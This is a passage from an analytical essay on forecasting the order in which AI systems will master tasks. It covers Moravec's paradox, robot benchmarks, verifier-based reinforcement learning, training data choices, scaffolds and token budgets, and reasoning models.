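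| Exam | Correlation with difficulty for students | Students' hardest third: share that over 90% of models solved | Students' easiest third: share that most models failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical licensing | 0.13 | 70.4% | 0.0% |
| Cambridge English reading | 0.31 | 22.1% | 0.4% |
| SAT reading and writing | 0.30 | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| SAT mathematics | 0.39 | 32.2% | 1.3% |

The correlations are low, but the mismatch is nearly all in one direction. Models do well on many questions that students find hard, and there are almost no questions that students find easy but most models get wrong. The medical exam has the lowest correlation partly because over 90% of the models solved three quarters of its questions, which leaves little variation in difficulty. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* reports correlations of 0.32 and 0.33 on two exams,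 each with more than 3,200 questions.

A particular model may fail a question that most models solve. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found that questions people find easy were also easier for models, but that larger and more heavily trained models were still not reliable on any range of easy questions.

More recent models can solve many of the problems that people fail. Van Noord and Voors (2026) wrote 200 Dutch puzzles for *The Shared Word*, each with three clues that point to different meanings of one word. Three people attempted each puzzle, and 54% of their answers were correct. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8%, so it missed about 22 puzzles. All three human answers were wrong on 43 puzzles, so the model must have solved at least about half of those.

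Three attempts per puzzle are too few to identify the hardest puzzles reliably. If every puzzle had been equally hard for people, all three solvers would still have missed about 19 of the 200 by chance. Some of the 43 were probably puzzles of ordinary difficulty that all three happened to miss, so the model may have solved a smaller share of the truly hard puzzles than of the 43.

### Using an order that fails a check

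If results depart from the order only by chance, the order is still useful as a set of probabilities. In the one-parameter model, when a system solves just one of two tasks, the probability that it solved the easier one depends only on the gap between their difficulties. That probability is 73% for a gap of one unit and 95% for a gap of three. A forecaster can therefore rely on the order of tasks that are far apart in difficulty and treat tasks that are close as tied.

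If two tasks' curves cross, the forecaster has to choose a solve threshold before ranking the tasks. If they cross at a score near the threshold, small errors in the slopes can reverse the order, so it is safer to predict that systems will reach the threshold on both tasks at about the same time. If the ranking comes from failure rates across all systems, recalculating it with only the strongest systems will show which tasks change places.

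If the evidence points to separate abilities, benchmarks should be ordered separately for each one, for example computer use and interpreting images. Each order may be accurate, but combining them requires forecasting how fast each ability will improve. A benchmark counts as solved when the first model from any company reaches the threshold, so one company's specialisation can move a benchmark earlier in the solve order even if it is still hard for every other company's models.

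When systems disagree about which tasks are hard, a forecaster should give more weight to recent leading models, since one of their successors will probably be the first to solve the remaining tasks. If every model gives the same wrong answer to a task, the forecaster should also check the answer key, which may be wrong.

If most students answer a written exam question correctly, most models probably will too. But a high failure rate among students is weak evidence that models will also fail, so a forecaster needs results from models to place such a question in the difficulty order.

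Passing all these checks supports an order only for the systems and ability levels in the data. The curves of two unsolved tasks may cross at an ability level that no system has reached, and no check on current results can detect that.

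## Moravec's paradox as a rule for predicting the order

Current results are a poor guide to tasks far beyond any existing system, so forecasters often rely instead on a general rule about which kinds of task are hard for machines. The best-known rule is Moravec's paradox. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but hard, perhaps impossible, to make them see and move about as well as a one-year-old child.

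Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, made a similar point in 1986 when he wrote that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". If so, people will misjudge which of their own abilities are complicated. The roboticist Rodney Brooks likewise complained that early researchers had equated intelligence with what highly educated scientists found challenging, such as chess and proving theorems, and had ignored what a four-year-old does without effort, such as telling a cup from a chair. Brooks went on to build robots that sensed and acted but did no reasoning. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, objected that AI research did not need robots, and that operating systems and databases were cheaper places to study complete agents.

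### An observation, a rule and a forecast

People use Moravec's name for at least three claims, and the evidence for each is different.

It is well documented that the AI programs of the 1970s and 1980s reasoned better than they saw or moved. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, recalls that programs for games and logical inference performed at modest human levels in the 1970s. Around 1980, a robot cart at Stanford needed five hours to cover 30 metres of an obstacle course.

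The inverse rule is that tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines, and vice versa. In 1994 the psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the main lesson of AI research is that "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems ...". If this were true, a forecaster could predict the order in which AI will solve tasks by reversing a ranking of their difficulty for people.

The forecast is that machines will master perception and movement last. It covers fewer tasks than the inverse rule but, unlike the observation, it extends to the future. In 2000, Moravec thought that computers might soon automate most information work and leave construction, repair, cleaning and transport to people. He expected this to be temporary, and wrote that by 2010 there might be human-sized robots that users could program for almost any simple chore.

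### The evolutionary explanation

Moravec's explanation for the paradox has four premises.

1. Natural selection improves skills gradually, so an old skill has had more improvement than a new one.
2. Perception and movement are hundreds of millions of years old, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old.
3. People use their most highly tuned skills without effort, so those skills seem simpler than they are.
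4. The more highly tuned a human skill is, the more engineers have to do to match it.

It follows that engineers should match human reasoning early and human perception and movement late, and that most people will expect the opposite.

Moravec supported the fourth premise by comparing brains with computers. People are very inefficient at arithmetic, using tens of billions of neurons to process about one digit a second, so even the first computers could do the work of thousands of clerks. The retina is far more efficient. It checks about a million regions of an image for edges and motion ten times a second, and a computer needs a few hundred instructions for each check. Matching the retina therefore takes over a billion instructions a second, but until about 1990 the computers available to robotics researchers managed about a million.

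Moravec scaled this estimate up to the whole brain and got about 100 trillion instructions a second, a million times what a personal computer could do in 1999. A million is about twenty doublings, so if computing power doubled every 12 to 18 months, the gap would close in 20 to 30 years. His estimate has held up well. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) puts the brain at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations a second, similar to the speed of a single H100, a common AI chip. Yet robots still struggle with chores, so a shortage of computing power can't be the whole explanation.

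The second premise is also disputed. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) accepts that reasoning is recent but doubts that it is a separate skill. He argues that it builds on abilities that animal brains evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so engineers may be unable to copy it without copying those abilities too. Moravec had praised programs such as STRIPS, a 1970s program that planned how to stack blocks. According to Narayanan, such programs worked well only in narrow domains with a complete set of rules. Open-ended reasoning also requires common sense, which believers in the paradox usually consider hard for machines.

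### Erdil's refinement

Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, thinks the first premise is incomplete. Basic communication is an old skill, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do. He therefore proposes that evolution will have tuned a skill highly only if it is old and being better at it greatly helped an animal survive and reproduce. Communication does not meet the second condition, since being good at it is of little use to an animal whose companions are bad at it.

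Erdil also argues that evolution can't have stored skills directly in the genome. At one byte per connection, the brain's 100 trillion connections hold about 100 terabytes. Erdil puts the human genome at about 400 megabytes, 250,000 times less. He argues that evolution must instead have improved the brain's general design and how it learns. By the age of 30, or after about a billion seconds, a person's brain has performed 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations. The leading AI systems of 2024 already used at least as much computation and far more data. Erdil concludes that where people were still better, their brains must have better learning algorithms. He expects to find these mostly in old skills that mattered for survival. For newer skills, AI can make up for worse algorithms with more data.

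Selection pressure in the distant past is hard to measure, so Erdil suggests using variation among people as a proxy, since strong selection leaves little of it. He would not expect one person's metabolism to be ten times as efficient as another's for genetic reasons, but one mathematician could easily be ten times as productive as another. The larger the gap between the median person and the best people after equal training, the earlier he expects machines to automate the task. He presents this as one signal among many.

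The proxy is weakened by the fact that the size of the gap depends on how it is measured. Usain Bolt's record for 100 metres is 9.58 seconds. Someone who needs 14 seconds takes only 1.46 times as long, but would almost never beat him. Chess players are usually compared by how often they win, so comparing race times with chess results would make chess look much more variable than running, even if the gaps were similar. The proxy needs a measure that is comparable across tasks, and Erdil does not propose one.

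His predicted order has two groups:

- **Earlier:** the abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, including AI research; software engineering; novels, music and digital art; and the parts of senior management that people can do remotely.
- **Later:** the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons.

Erdil groups jobs by whether they demand dexterity and complex perception, so he does not put teachers and pharmacists in the later group, even though they generally work in person. He gives no order within either group. Of the 21 possible pairs among the seven kinds of work, his prediction therefore covers only the 12 that combine an earlier kind with a later one.

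### Tasks that nobody talks about

According to Narayanan, nobody has tested the paradox. Testing it would mean measuring how hard each task in a sample is for people and for AI, then comparing the two. The usual examples are a poor sample because AI researchers mostly discuss two of the four combinations of easy or hard for people with easy or hard for AI. The table uses Narayanan's examples.

| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
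|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | Measuring an image's brightness; tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer |
| Hard for people | Searching the web | Predicting hit songs; reading undeciphered scripts |

Tasks that are easy for both people and AI are too dull to mention, and researchers seldom discuss tasks that are hard for both because they make so little progress on them. Soccer is interesting because people show that it is possible, and web search is interesting because it is so useful. Leaving out the first two kinds of task creates a selection effect, a false pattern that comes from the choice of examples.

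The effect can be very large. Suppose that each of the four cells contains 40 tasks. Knowing whether a task is hard for people then reveals nothing about whether it is hard for AI, and the correlation is 0. Now suppose that researchers discuss every task in the two cells where people and AI differ, but only 4 tasks in each of the cells where they agree. If each agreeing cell has a tasks and each differing cell has d, the correlation is

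(a − d) / (a + d)

which gives (4 − 40)/(4 + 40), or about −0.82. A strong inverse rule has appeared from nothing.

The same selection can even make a positive correlation look negative. With 60 tasks in each agreeing cell and 20 in each differing cell, the true correlation is 0.5, so tasks that are hard for people tend to be hard for AI. If researchers discuss all the tasks in the differing cells but only a tenth of those in the agreeing cells, 6 remain in each agreeing cell, and the correlation among the discussed tasks is −0.54. We therefore can't tell from a list of famous examples whether the inverse rule is true.

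Narayanan goes further and concludes that the paradox has no predictive power, but his argument doesn't establish this. Without evidence for the rule, we don't know how difficulty for people correlates with difficulty for machines. The forecast about perception and movement also doesn't require a negative correlation across all tasks. It could be right even if hard exam questions were harder than easy ones for both people and machines.

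In the exam comparison described earlier, questions that were harder for students also tended to be slightly harder for language models on all four exams. This is direct evidence against the inverse rule for written questions, but it doesn't help forecast progress on physical work.

A fair test would need a list of tasks compiled without regard to how well machines do them. BEHAVIOR, a benchmark of 1,000 simulated household activities, is a partial model. Its activities reflect real human needs, according to Stanford's *Announcing the 1st BEHAVIOR Challenge @ NeurIPS 2025*. But most adults can do most household chores, so the chores vary too little in how hard they are for people. The list would also need professional work, problems that almost nobody can solve, and trivial jobs that programmers automated decades ago.

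Researchers would then have to draw tasks from the list at random and decide beforehand how finely to divide them, since cleaning a kitchen could count as one task or twenty. With 100 tasks and no real relation, chance would typically produce a correlation of about 0.1 in either direction, and a much smaller sample could easily produce a misleadingly large one. To test the forecast, researchers would also need the date when a machine first passed a fixed threshold on each task. Even then, some tasks would be solved early only because more people had worked on them.

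### Vision, language and mathematics

Vision was once a standard example of the paradox. Object recognition improved sharply in about 2012, when researchers began to train large neural networks on graphics chips. Narayanan points out that most of the scientific ideas dated from the 1980s, before *Mind Children* appeared, and that researchers had lacked the hardware.

This partly supports Moravec's account of computing power. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that in the early 1970s his laboratory's computer was far too slow to process simple stereo images in real time. His adviser, John McCarthy, believed that existing computers were powerful enough for human-level AI and only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec was closer to the truth about object recognition. But the breakthrough counts against the forecast that perception comes last, because machines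 became good at recognising objects years before they could hold a fluent conversation or do research mathematics.

Whether progress in language fits the paradox depends on which version one uses. Moravec once listed language and common sense alongside seeing and hearing as natural human abilities at which computers were worst. By that standard, fluent chatbots arrived surprisingly early. Their timing does fit a version based on the age of a skill, because language is much newer than walking or seeing. Erdil makes this point, but he was explaining something that had already happened. Language models also learned to converse and write programs without controlling a robot, which fits the argument in *Intelligence without Robots* better than Brooks's approach.

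Models' common sense has improved too. *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that over about a year and a half, models came close to the average person's score on SimpleBench, a set of trick questions. Some still made odd mistakes, such as advising a person to walk to a nearby car wash to get their car cleaned.

Mathematics is the strongest evidence for the forecast based on Moravec's paradox. In 2026, AI systems solved open problems in mathematics, while robots still could not do most housework. In January of that year, Narayanan wrote that AI was far from replacing human expertise in open-ended fields such as law and scientific research. The year's results weaken that claim for mathematics, but they are consistent with his suggestion that a lack of verifiers may limit reasoning, because a program can check a formal proof.

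Recognising objects is only one part of vision. In the same May 2026 article, Epoch AI judges that visual and spatial reasoning lag behind reasoning about text, though they are improving quickly. Its staff laid out and labelled the parts of an IKEA product, gave AI systems the instruction manual and asked which step first used each part. The best models scored around 40%. In light tests, people seemed to manage the task in well under half an hour.

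A similar gap appears when models have to act on what they see. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) tested five Claude models on everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved safely when the situations were described in text. When they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often failed to understand their surroundings, and one model brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so these rates would not apply to ordinary use.

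### Robots

In *Where Autonomy Works*, Rivière and Denain (2026) graded the best robot at each of 14 tasks in February 2026. The table separates tasks that mainly involve handling objects from those that mainly involve getting around.

| Grade | Handling objects | Getting around |
|---|---|---|
| Production deployment | Picking varied items in a warehouse | Underwater inspection |
| Pilot deployment | None | Delivering food; transporting a person inside a building |
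| Validated in the lab | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom | None |
| Significant limits in the lab | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash | None |
| Early research | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals | None |

All three navigation tasks had reached at least the pilot stage, compared with one of the eleven handling tasks. The reason Rivière and Denain give is that a robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. The age of the skills can't explain the difference, since animals navigated long before any of them had hands.

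Robots have beaten people at some sports. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, a robot ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, faster than Bolt's record. Scientific American's *The humanoid robot ‘Olympics’ is as ridiculous as it is impressive* reports that most of the sprinters then crashed into a padded wall. In the same article, Brooks warns against assuming that a robot that does one thing well is as generally competent as a person. Sprinting on a clear track requires little of the perception and adjustment that people use to run through a crowd.

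The roboticist Benjie Holson wanted a test closer to what people would use a robot for. His list from September 2025, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, has five events, each with a bronze, a silver and a gold task. For laundry, the tasks are to fold an inside-out T-shirt, turn a sock inside out, and hang up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out. The medals are an expert's ranking of how difficult the tasks are for robots, made before anyone had tried most of them. Holson expected robots to complete some of the bronze tasks within a month or two and most of the hardest tasks within 18 months, but he expected the dress shirt to take three to ten years.

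Robots completed nearly all of the tasks in three months. Most of the successes came from one company, Physical Intelligence, and are described in its *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025). The company started with a model already trained on many kinds of robot data and, for most tasks, added less than nine hours of demonstrations. Its robots opened a self-closing door and went through it, used a key, made a peanut butter sandwich and washed a greasy pan. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* credits the company with 11 of the 15 tasks. That count seems to include peeling an orange, which the robot did with a tool, against the rules.

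The medals predicted the solve order only roughly. A robot had already won gold for going through a pull door when Holson published a harder list, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, but nobody had claimed silver for going through a self-closing push door. Physical Intelligence thought the sandwich, a silver task, was harder than the key, a gold task. The two gold tasks it failed to complete under the rules were physically impossible for its robot, whose gripper was, for example, too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve. A task's difficulty therefore depends partly on the robot's hands, which no measure of reasoning or evolutionary age includes.

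These results also depend heavily on the solve threshold. The robots succeeded in 52% of attempts on average. At that rate, a robot given five independent chores would complete all of them about 4% of the time. Holson told Scientific American that the same robot might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock, and that each step towards handling such changes seems to take about ten times as much data. Even so, he now thinks home robots are at least six years away, down from his earlier estimate of at least 15.

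General-purpose models are starting to control robots directly. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra choose every movement target for simulated robot arms, with no extra training. It succeeded in 22.5% of 2,100 attempts at 42 tasks, more than any of 40 models built for robots. GPT-5.5's success rate was 0.9%. The comparison with the robot models slightly favors Astra, because it received written task descriptions that they did not. On tasks that require precision, Astra succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 20.4% for one of the robot models.

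Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*, found the same pattern in four general-purpose models.

| Kind of task | Range of scores |
|---|---|
| Following instructions | 86–99% |
| Spatial reasoning | 69–83% |
| Handling objects | 39–47% |

The leading robot models in the comparison scored 63% to 66% on handling objects. All four general-purpose models were better at understanding the task than at carrying it out.

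Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) describes ten tasks for a simulated humanoid. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at adding a number on an abacus, playing a melody on a toy piano and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model walked to its goal every time. But in 90 attempts across all models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. Picking up loose or soft objects and placing them somewhere awkward seems to be much harder than touching things that stay put. Sliding beads and pressing keys are also physical skills, so the results do not fit a simple division between thinking and moving.

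The language models that failed at the dishwasher had five practice attempts, and robots trained for the job do better. Rivière and Denain describe one that loads dishes, adds detergent and starts the wash, though it handles only larger items. Language models can also use skills that a robot already has. In *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), Astra directed a humanoid through ready-made skills, such as walking, picking things up and opening drawers, and the robot tidied a kitchen it had never seen. This was a demonstration with no reported success rate, but it fits the conclusion of *VICTR* (2026) that Astra is already a capable planner and that physical execution is the bottleneck.

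### Which version survives

Moravec's observation that computers were better at reasoning than at perception and movement was correct for the AI programs of his time. There is little evidence for the inverse rule, that tasks hard for people are easy for AI and vice versa, because its best-known examples are a biased sample and exam results contradict it. The broad forecast that AI would master perception and movement last is wrong, because object recognition came before fluent conversation, and robots navigate well and run faster than people.

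The record better fits a narrower forecast that machines will do most work with text and code before they can reliably handle unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar places. Erdil's order is close to this and has done well so far. AI is clearly further along in mathematics and software than in the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons, which accounts for six of his 12 pairs. It is probably further along in art too, which adds three more. The remaining three involve management and are harder to score, because Erdil expected AI to make managers more productive without taking over their jobs.

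This is a weaker success than it may seem, because a forecaster who assumed in December 2024 that AI would continue to do best at what it already did best would have made most of the same predictions. Language models were already writing code and image generators were popular, while robots failed at most chores. Research mathematics was the boldest part of Erdil's order, since AI still played only a small role in that field.

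The order also doesn't prove that evolution is the reason for it. Physical Intelligence attributes the paradox to a lack of data. People write a great deal about mathematics and programming, but nobody posts detailed instructions for moving an arm while scrubbing a pan. When the company trained a model on the same household tasks without its usual robot data, the model never succeeded. Both explanations predict that AI will master software before housework, so seeing that order doesn't show which explanation is right.

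The narrower version is most useful to a forecaster for comparing broad groups of tasks when there are no results from machines. It can't rank two household chores or predict how much time will separate the groups. Forecasts of household robots have been wrong in both directions. Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite an analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who said in 2005 that he expected every household in the country to have a robot by 2020. Holson found that robots completed most of his first list about 15 months sooner than he expected, and he was less confident in his guesses about the second.

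## What moves a task earlier or later in the order

A difficulty order that is accurate when a researcher draws it up can be wrong two years later. By then, developers may have found a way to check one kind of task automatically, added or removed training data, given models better tools and bigger budgets, or invented a new training method. These changes affect some tasks more than others, so they can change the order as well as speed up overall progress.

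### Automatic checking

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its better attempts. When a task has a verifier, a program that checks automatically whether an answer is right, producing the rewards takes almost no work. In one common method, group relative policy optimization, the model writes several answers to the same problem, and the verifier scores each one 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The training program then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25, so the right answers are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. If all eight are wrong, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from the problem.

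For this reason, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the main difficulty as exploring a huge space of answers in which successes may be rare. A model with a 20% chance of solving a problem will succeed at least once in eight attempts 83% of the time, compared with 8% for a model with a 1% chance. A verifier therefore helps most with tasks the model already solves occasionally.

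Mathematics and code suit this kind of training because a program can compare a final answer with a key, check a formal proof or run tests, usually in seconds and as often as needed. Legal arguments have no such check, since a court takes months to rule and a good argument may still lose. Business strategies are even harder to check, because their results may take years to appear and nobody can rerun the same market with a different plan.

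In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei considers a task easy to verify if people agree on what a good solution is, if checks are fast, accurate and easy to repeat many times, and if they can rank solutions by quality instead of only passing or failing them. His evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and have been solved. But he points out that a benchmark that is hard to verify would be unlikely to become popular, so there are few such tasks for comparison.

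Narayanan speculates in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that a lack of verifiers may limit AI in open domains such as law. A chess program can play millions of games and learn at once who won, but no model can write millions of legal arguments and get quick, accurate feedback on each. AI researcher Andrej Karpathy likewise expects creative and strategic work to lag behind tasks that resemble puzzles with a correct answer.

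A controlled experiment partly supports both sides. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small language model on 5,000 prompts each, changing only the kind of prompt and the source of the reward. The reward came from either a verifier or a reward model, a second neural network trained on people's preferences to score whole responses. The table shows the scores on two sets of competition mathematics problems, MATH500 and the harder AIME, and on AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges responses to open-ended requests.

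| Training | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 7.7% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics prompts, verifier | 79.8% | 14.3% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics prompts, reward model | 78.8% | 12.5% | 34.3% |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2% | 11.7% | 61.2% |

Some results support Narayanan. Training with a verifier produced the best results on the hardest mathematics, while open-ended answers lagged far behind. Yet a model trained on chat prompts, without ever seeing a reference answer, almost matched the verifier-trained model on MATH500 and improved the most at open-ended requests. Developers can therefore train for tasks that have no verifier if they have a good enough substitute. Training on one kind of task can also improve performance on another. Training on mathematics with a verifier raised the score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 58.5% to 82.9%, although the prompts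 contained almost no programming.

The experiment used a model with only 4 billion parameters, and most of the gains in mathematics appeared with just 1,000 prompts, so the training may mainly have brought out skills the model already had. Longer training might make a verifier more useful, because it gives a model more time to learn to exploit a reward model's errors. Writing chat responses that a judge rates highly is also much easier than winning a lawsuit.

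Evidence from the largest models is also mixed. The open mathematical problems that AI solved in 2026 fit Narayanan's suggestion, but METR's ratings of work that needs human judgement rose in the same year. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes reinforcement learning across hundreds of domains at once, with gains in all of them. If developers can build usable verifiers for that many kinds of work, fewer tasks will be solved late for lack of one.

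New verifiers can therefore help an analyst predict which tasks will be solved sooner. Wei notes that people can make a task easier to check by preparing for it, for example by writing thorough tests for a programming problem. If models already solve the task occasionally, this will probably move it earlier in the order. A widening gap between automatic scores and human judges' scores on similar work is a sign that verifiers are driving the progress.

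### Training data and developers' priorities

A benchmark is also solved earlier when developers train models for the kind of task it contains. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this from training on the test questions themselves, which is cheating. They compared 56 language models from before and after November 2023, about when developers began reporting that they added exam-style questions to their training data. For the same amount of training computation, the newer models scored 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

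The researchers then gave every model the same extra training. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each benchmark, which was not statistically significant. Their earlier lead had apparently come from having had more of this kind of training.

Much of that practice was with the question format. On ARC (the science questions) and HellaSwag (a commonsense test), the model's answer is normally the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. In this format, newer and older models did about equally well. When the researchers listed the options and asked the models to choose one, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. The change in format made the same questions relatively harder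 for the older models.

Practice can move a task much earlier in the order. Without it, the older models scored no better than chance on MMLU until their training used about 1.3 × 10²² operations. After 64,000 practice examples, they began to beat chance at about 5.6 × 10²⁰ operations, or 23 times less. A forecaster who sees a sudden jump on one benchmark can test for this effect by changing the question format or by giving old and new models the same practice. If the new models' lead disappears, the jump is a poor reason to expect progress on other tasks.

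Removing relevant training data moves a task later in the order. To limit misuse, the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released version solved 81% of tasks on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, while a version trained with that material left in solved 90.5%. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%.

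The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the model kept five sixths of its improvement over K3. One likely reason is that exploiting a flaw takes general programming skill, which the company was trying to increase. Another is that K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, so cuts to the new data would not have removed abilities K3 already had. Whether the cuts changed the solve order depends on the score required to count the test as solved. Both versions pass a threshold of 80%, but only the unreleased version passes 90%.

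One company's cuts may also delay a task only briefly, because another developer's model may solve it first. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's rival model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test. The sign of missing data is a score well below what the model's results on related skills, in this case programming, would predict. The developer's release notes may then confirm the cause.

Priorities differ among companies even when nobody removes anything. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, found that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 73.5% on Cybench, the set of security puzzles, and 63.0% on SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic's Opus 4 scored 46.9% and 66.7%, which reverses the order of the two benchmarks. Opus 4 slightly outscored GPT-5 on another security test, CVE-Bench, so its lower Cybench score doesn't mean it was bad at security in general.

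A pattern that lasts for several generations of one company's models is better evidence of its priorities. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, Claude models have been better at software engineering, and worse at mathematics, than expected from their general level. The software advantage has lasted across most generations. The gap in mathematics was smaller for the versions released in early 2026, so priorities, or their effects, can change within a year.

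### Tools, scaffolds and budgets

A tool can make the hardest step of a task easy, as Python does for long calculations. A larger token budget lets a model try several approaches and correct its mistakes, which helps more with a long proof than with a question that depends on knowing one fact. Because tools and larger budgets help some tasks more than others, which of two benchmarks looks harder can depend on the test conditions.

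McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested this at the UK's AI Security Institute. They gave six models the same simple scaffold on five benchmarks and allowed up to 999 submissions per run. The first two columns of numbers show how far they raised the token limit above its usual level and how many points this added. The last two show the share of runs that succeeded on the first submission and on any submission. These shares are approximate because they are derived from the reported gains and ratios.

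| Benchmark | Increase in token limit | Points gained | First submission | Any submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 78 times | 11.9 | 24% | 42% |
| FrontierMath | 10 times | 11.7 | 58% | 64% |
| TerminalBench | 1.4 times | 1.3 | 55% | 65% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 1.9 times | 0.3 | 53% | 68% |
| HealthBench | 625 times | 0.3 | 35% | 50% |

On the first submission, FrontierMath was easier for the models than SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repairs, but it was harder when they could submit repeatedly. The models, scaffold and problems were the same, so the number of submissions allowed was the only cause of the reversal. The result is tentative, though, because the study used only 12 FrontierMath problems, and the averages may hide models for which the order stayed the same.

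SWE-Bench Pro scores rose little with a larger token budget, but the researchers less than doubled its usual limit of 16 million tokens. Scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, rose equally little with a limit 625 times as high, which is much stronger evidence that extra tokens don't help there.

A token budget is too small if the score is still rising when the tokens run out. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the limit with the score at half the limit and convert the difference to points per tenfold increase in tokens. If a model scores 60% with 5 million tokens and 61% with 10 million, it is gaining about 3.3 points per tenfold increase. They treat a gain below 1 point as a plateau. On TerminalBench, a set of tasks that agents do through a computer's command line, all six models were still gaining more than that at 10 million tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest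 models levelled off early while the newer ones mostly kept improving, so an order based on a small budget may place hard mathematics too late.

Changing the scaffold can have a larger effect than any of these budget increases. CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the benchmark's standard scaffold and 78% with Anthropic's scaffold, Claude Code. Correcting grading errors raised the second score to 95%. The older Opus 4.1 fell from 51% to 42% when switched to Claude Code. It dropped from first to last among four Claude models, even though its Claude Code run cost $332, compared with $87 for Opus 4.5, according to the leaderboard page *Claude Code*.

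Switching to Claude Code does not help on some other tasks. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that Claude Code did not outperform METR's usual scaffolds in measuring Opus 4.5's time horizon. Adopting Claude Code would therefore have moved CORE-Bench earlier in the order relative to METR's tasks. But the two comparisons started from different scaffolds, and CORE-Bench's may have suited Opus 4.5 badly. The scaffold's creators suspect that its detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, held back a stronger one.

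On software repairs, scaffolds usually matter much less than models. In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) analyzed SWE-bench Verified results for 10 models and 10 scaffolds that appeared in several combinations. Models accounted for 81% of the variation in ability, scaffolds for 14% and particular pairings for 5%. Bulut's statistical test rejects the earlier conclusion by Ge and colleagues that pairings don't matter at all. For example, a scaffold from the company EPAM gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet its best result, 53%, but GPT-4o only 26%, while two other scaffolds brought GPT-4o to 38% or 39%.

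Neither analysis can show whether scaffolds change the order of the tasks, because both assign each task the same difficulty under every scaffold. A researcher would have to estimate the difficulties separately for each scaffold and compare them.

### Reasoning models

A new method can change the order for every developer at about the same time. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. On the 2024 AIME, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average and o1 solved 74%. On Codeforces programming problems, OpenAI placed GPT-4o at the 11th percentile of human contestants and o1 at the 89th. The improvement in writing was far smaller. When people compared answers from GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early version of o1, they strongly preferred o1-preview for mathematics and programming but not for personal writing.

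Writing out its reasoning helps a model more with a long derivation than with a letter to a friend, largely because the model can notice a contradiction in the derivation and go back. A letter has few steps to check, and the model can't work out which version the reader will like by thinking longer. Training probably widens the difference, since developers had verifiers for mathematics and code.

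Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* measures the gain by how much more computation an ordinary model would need in its initial training to do equally well. For early reasoning models, the answer was about 10 times as much on GPQA, MATH and a mock AIME. *METR Time Horizons* cites an estimate that training computation has grown by a factor of 3 to 4 a year. At that rate, a tenfold gain equals about 1.7 to 2.1 years of growth. A benchmark that gets the full gain can therefore be solved before one that gets none, even if a forecaster had expected it to be solved a year and a half after the other.

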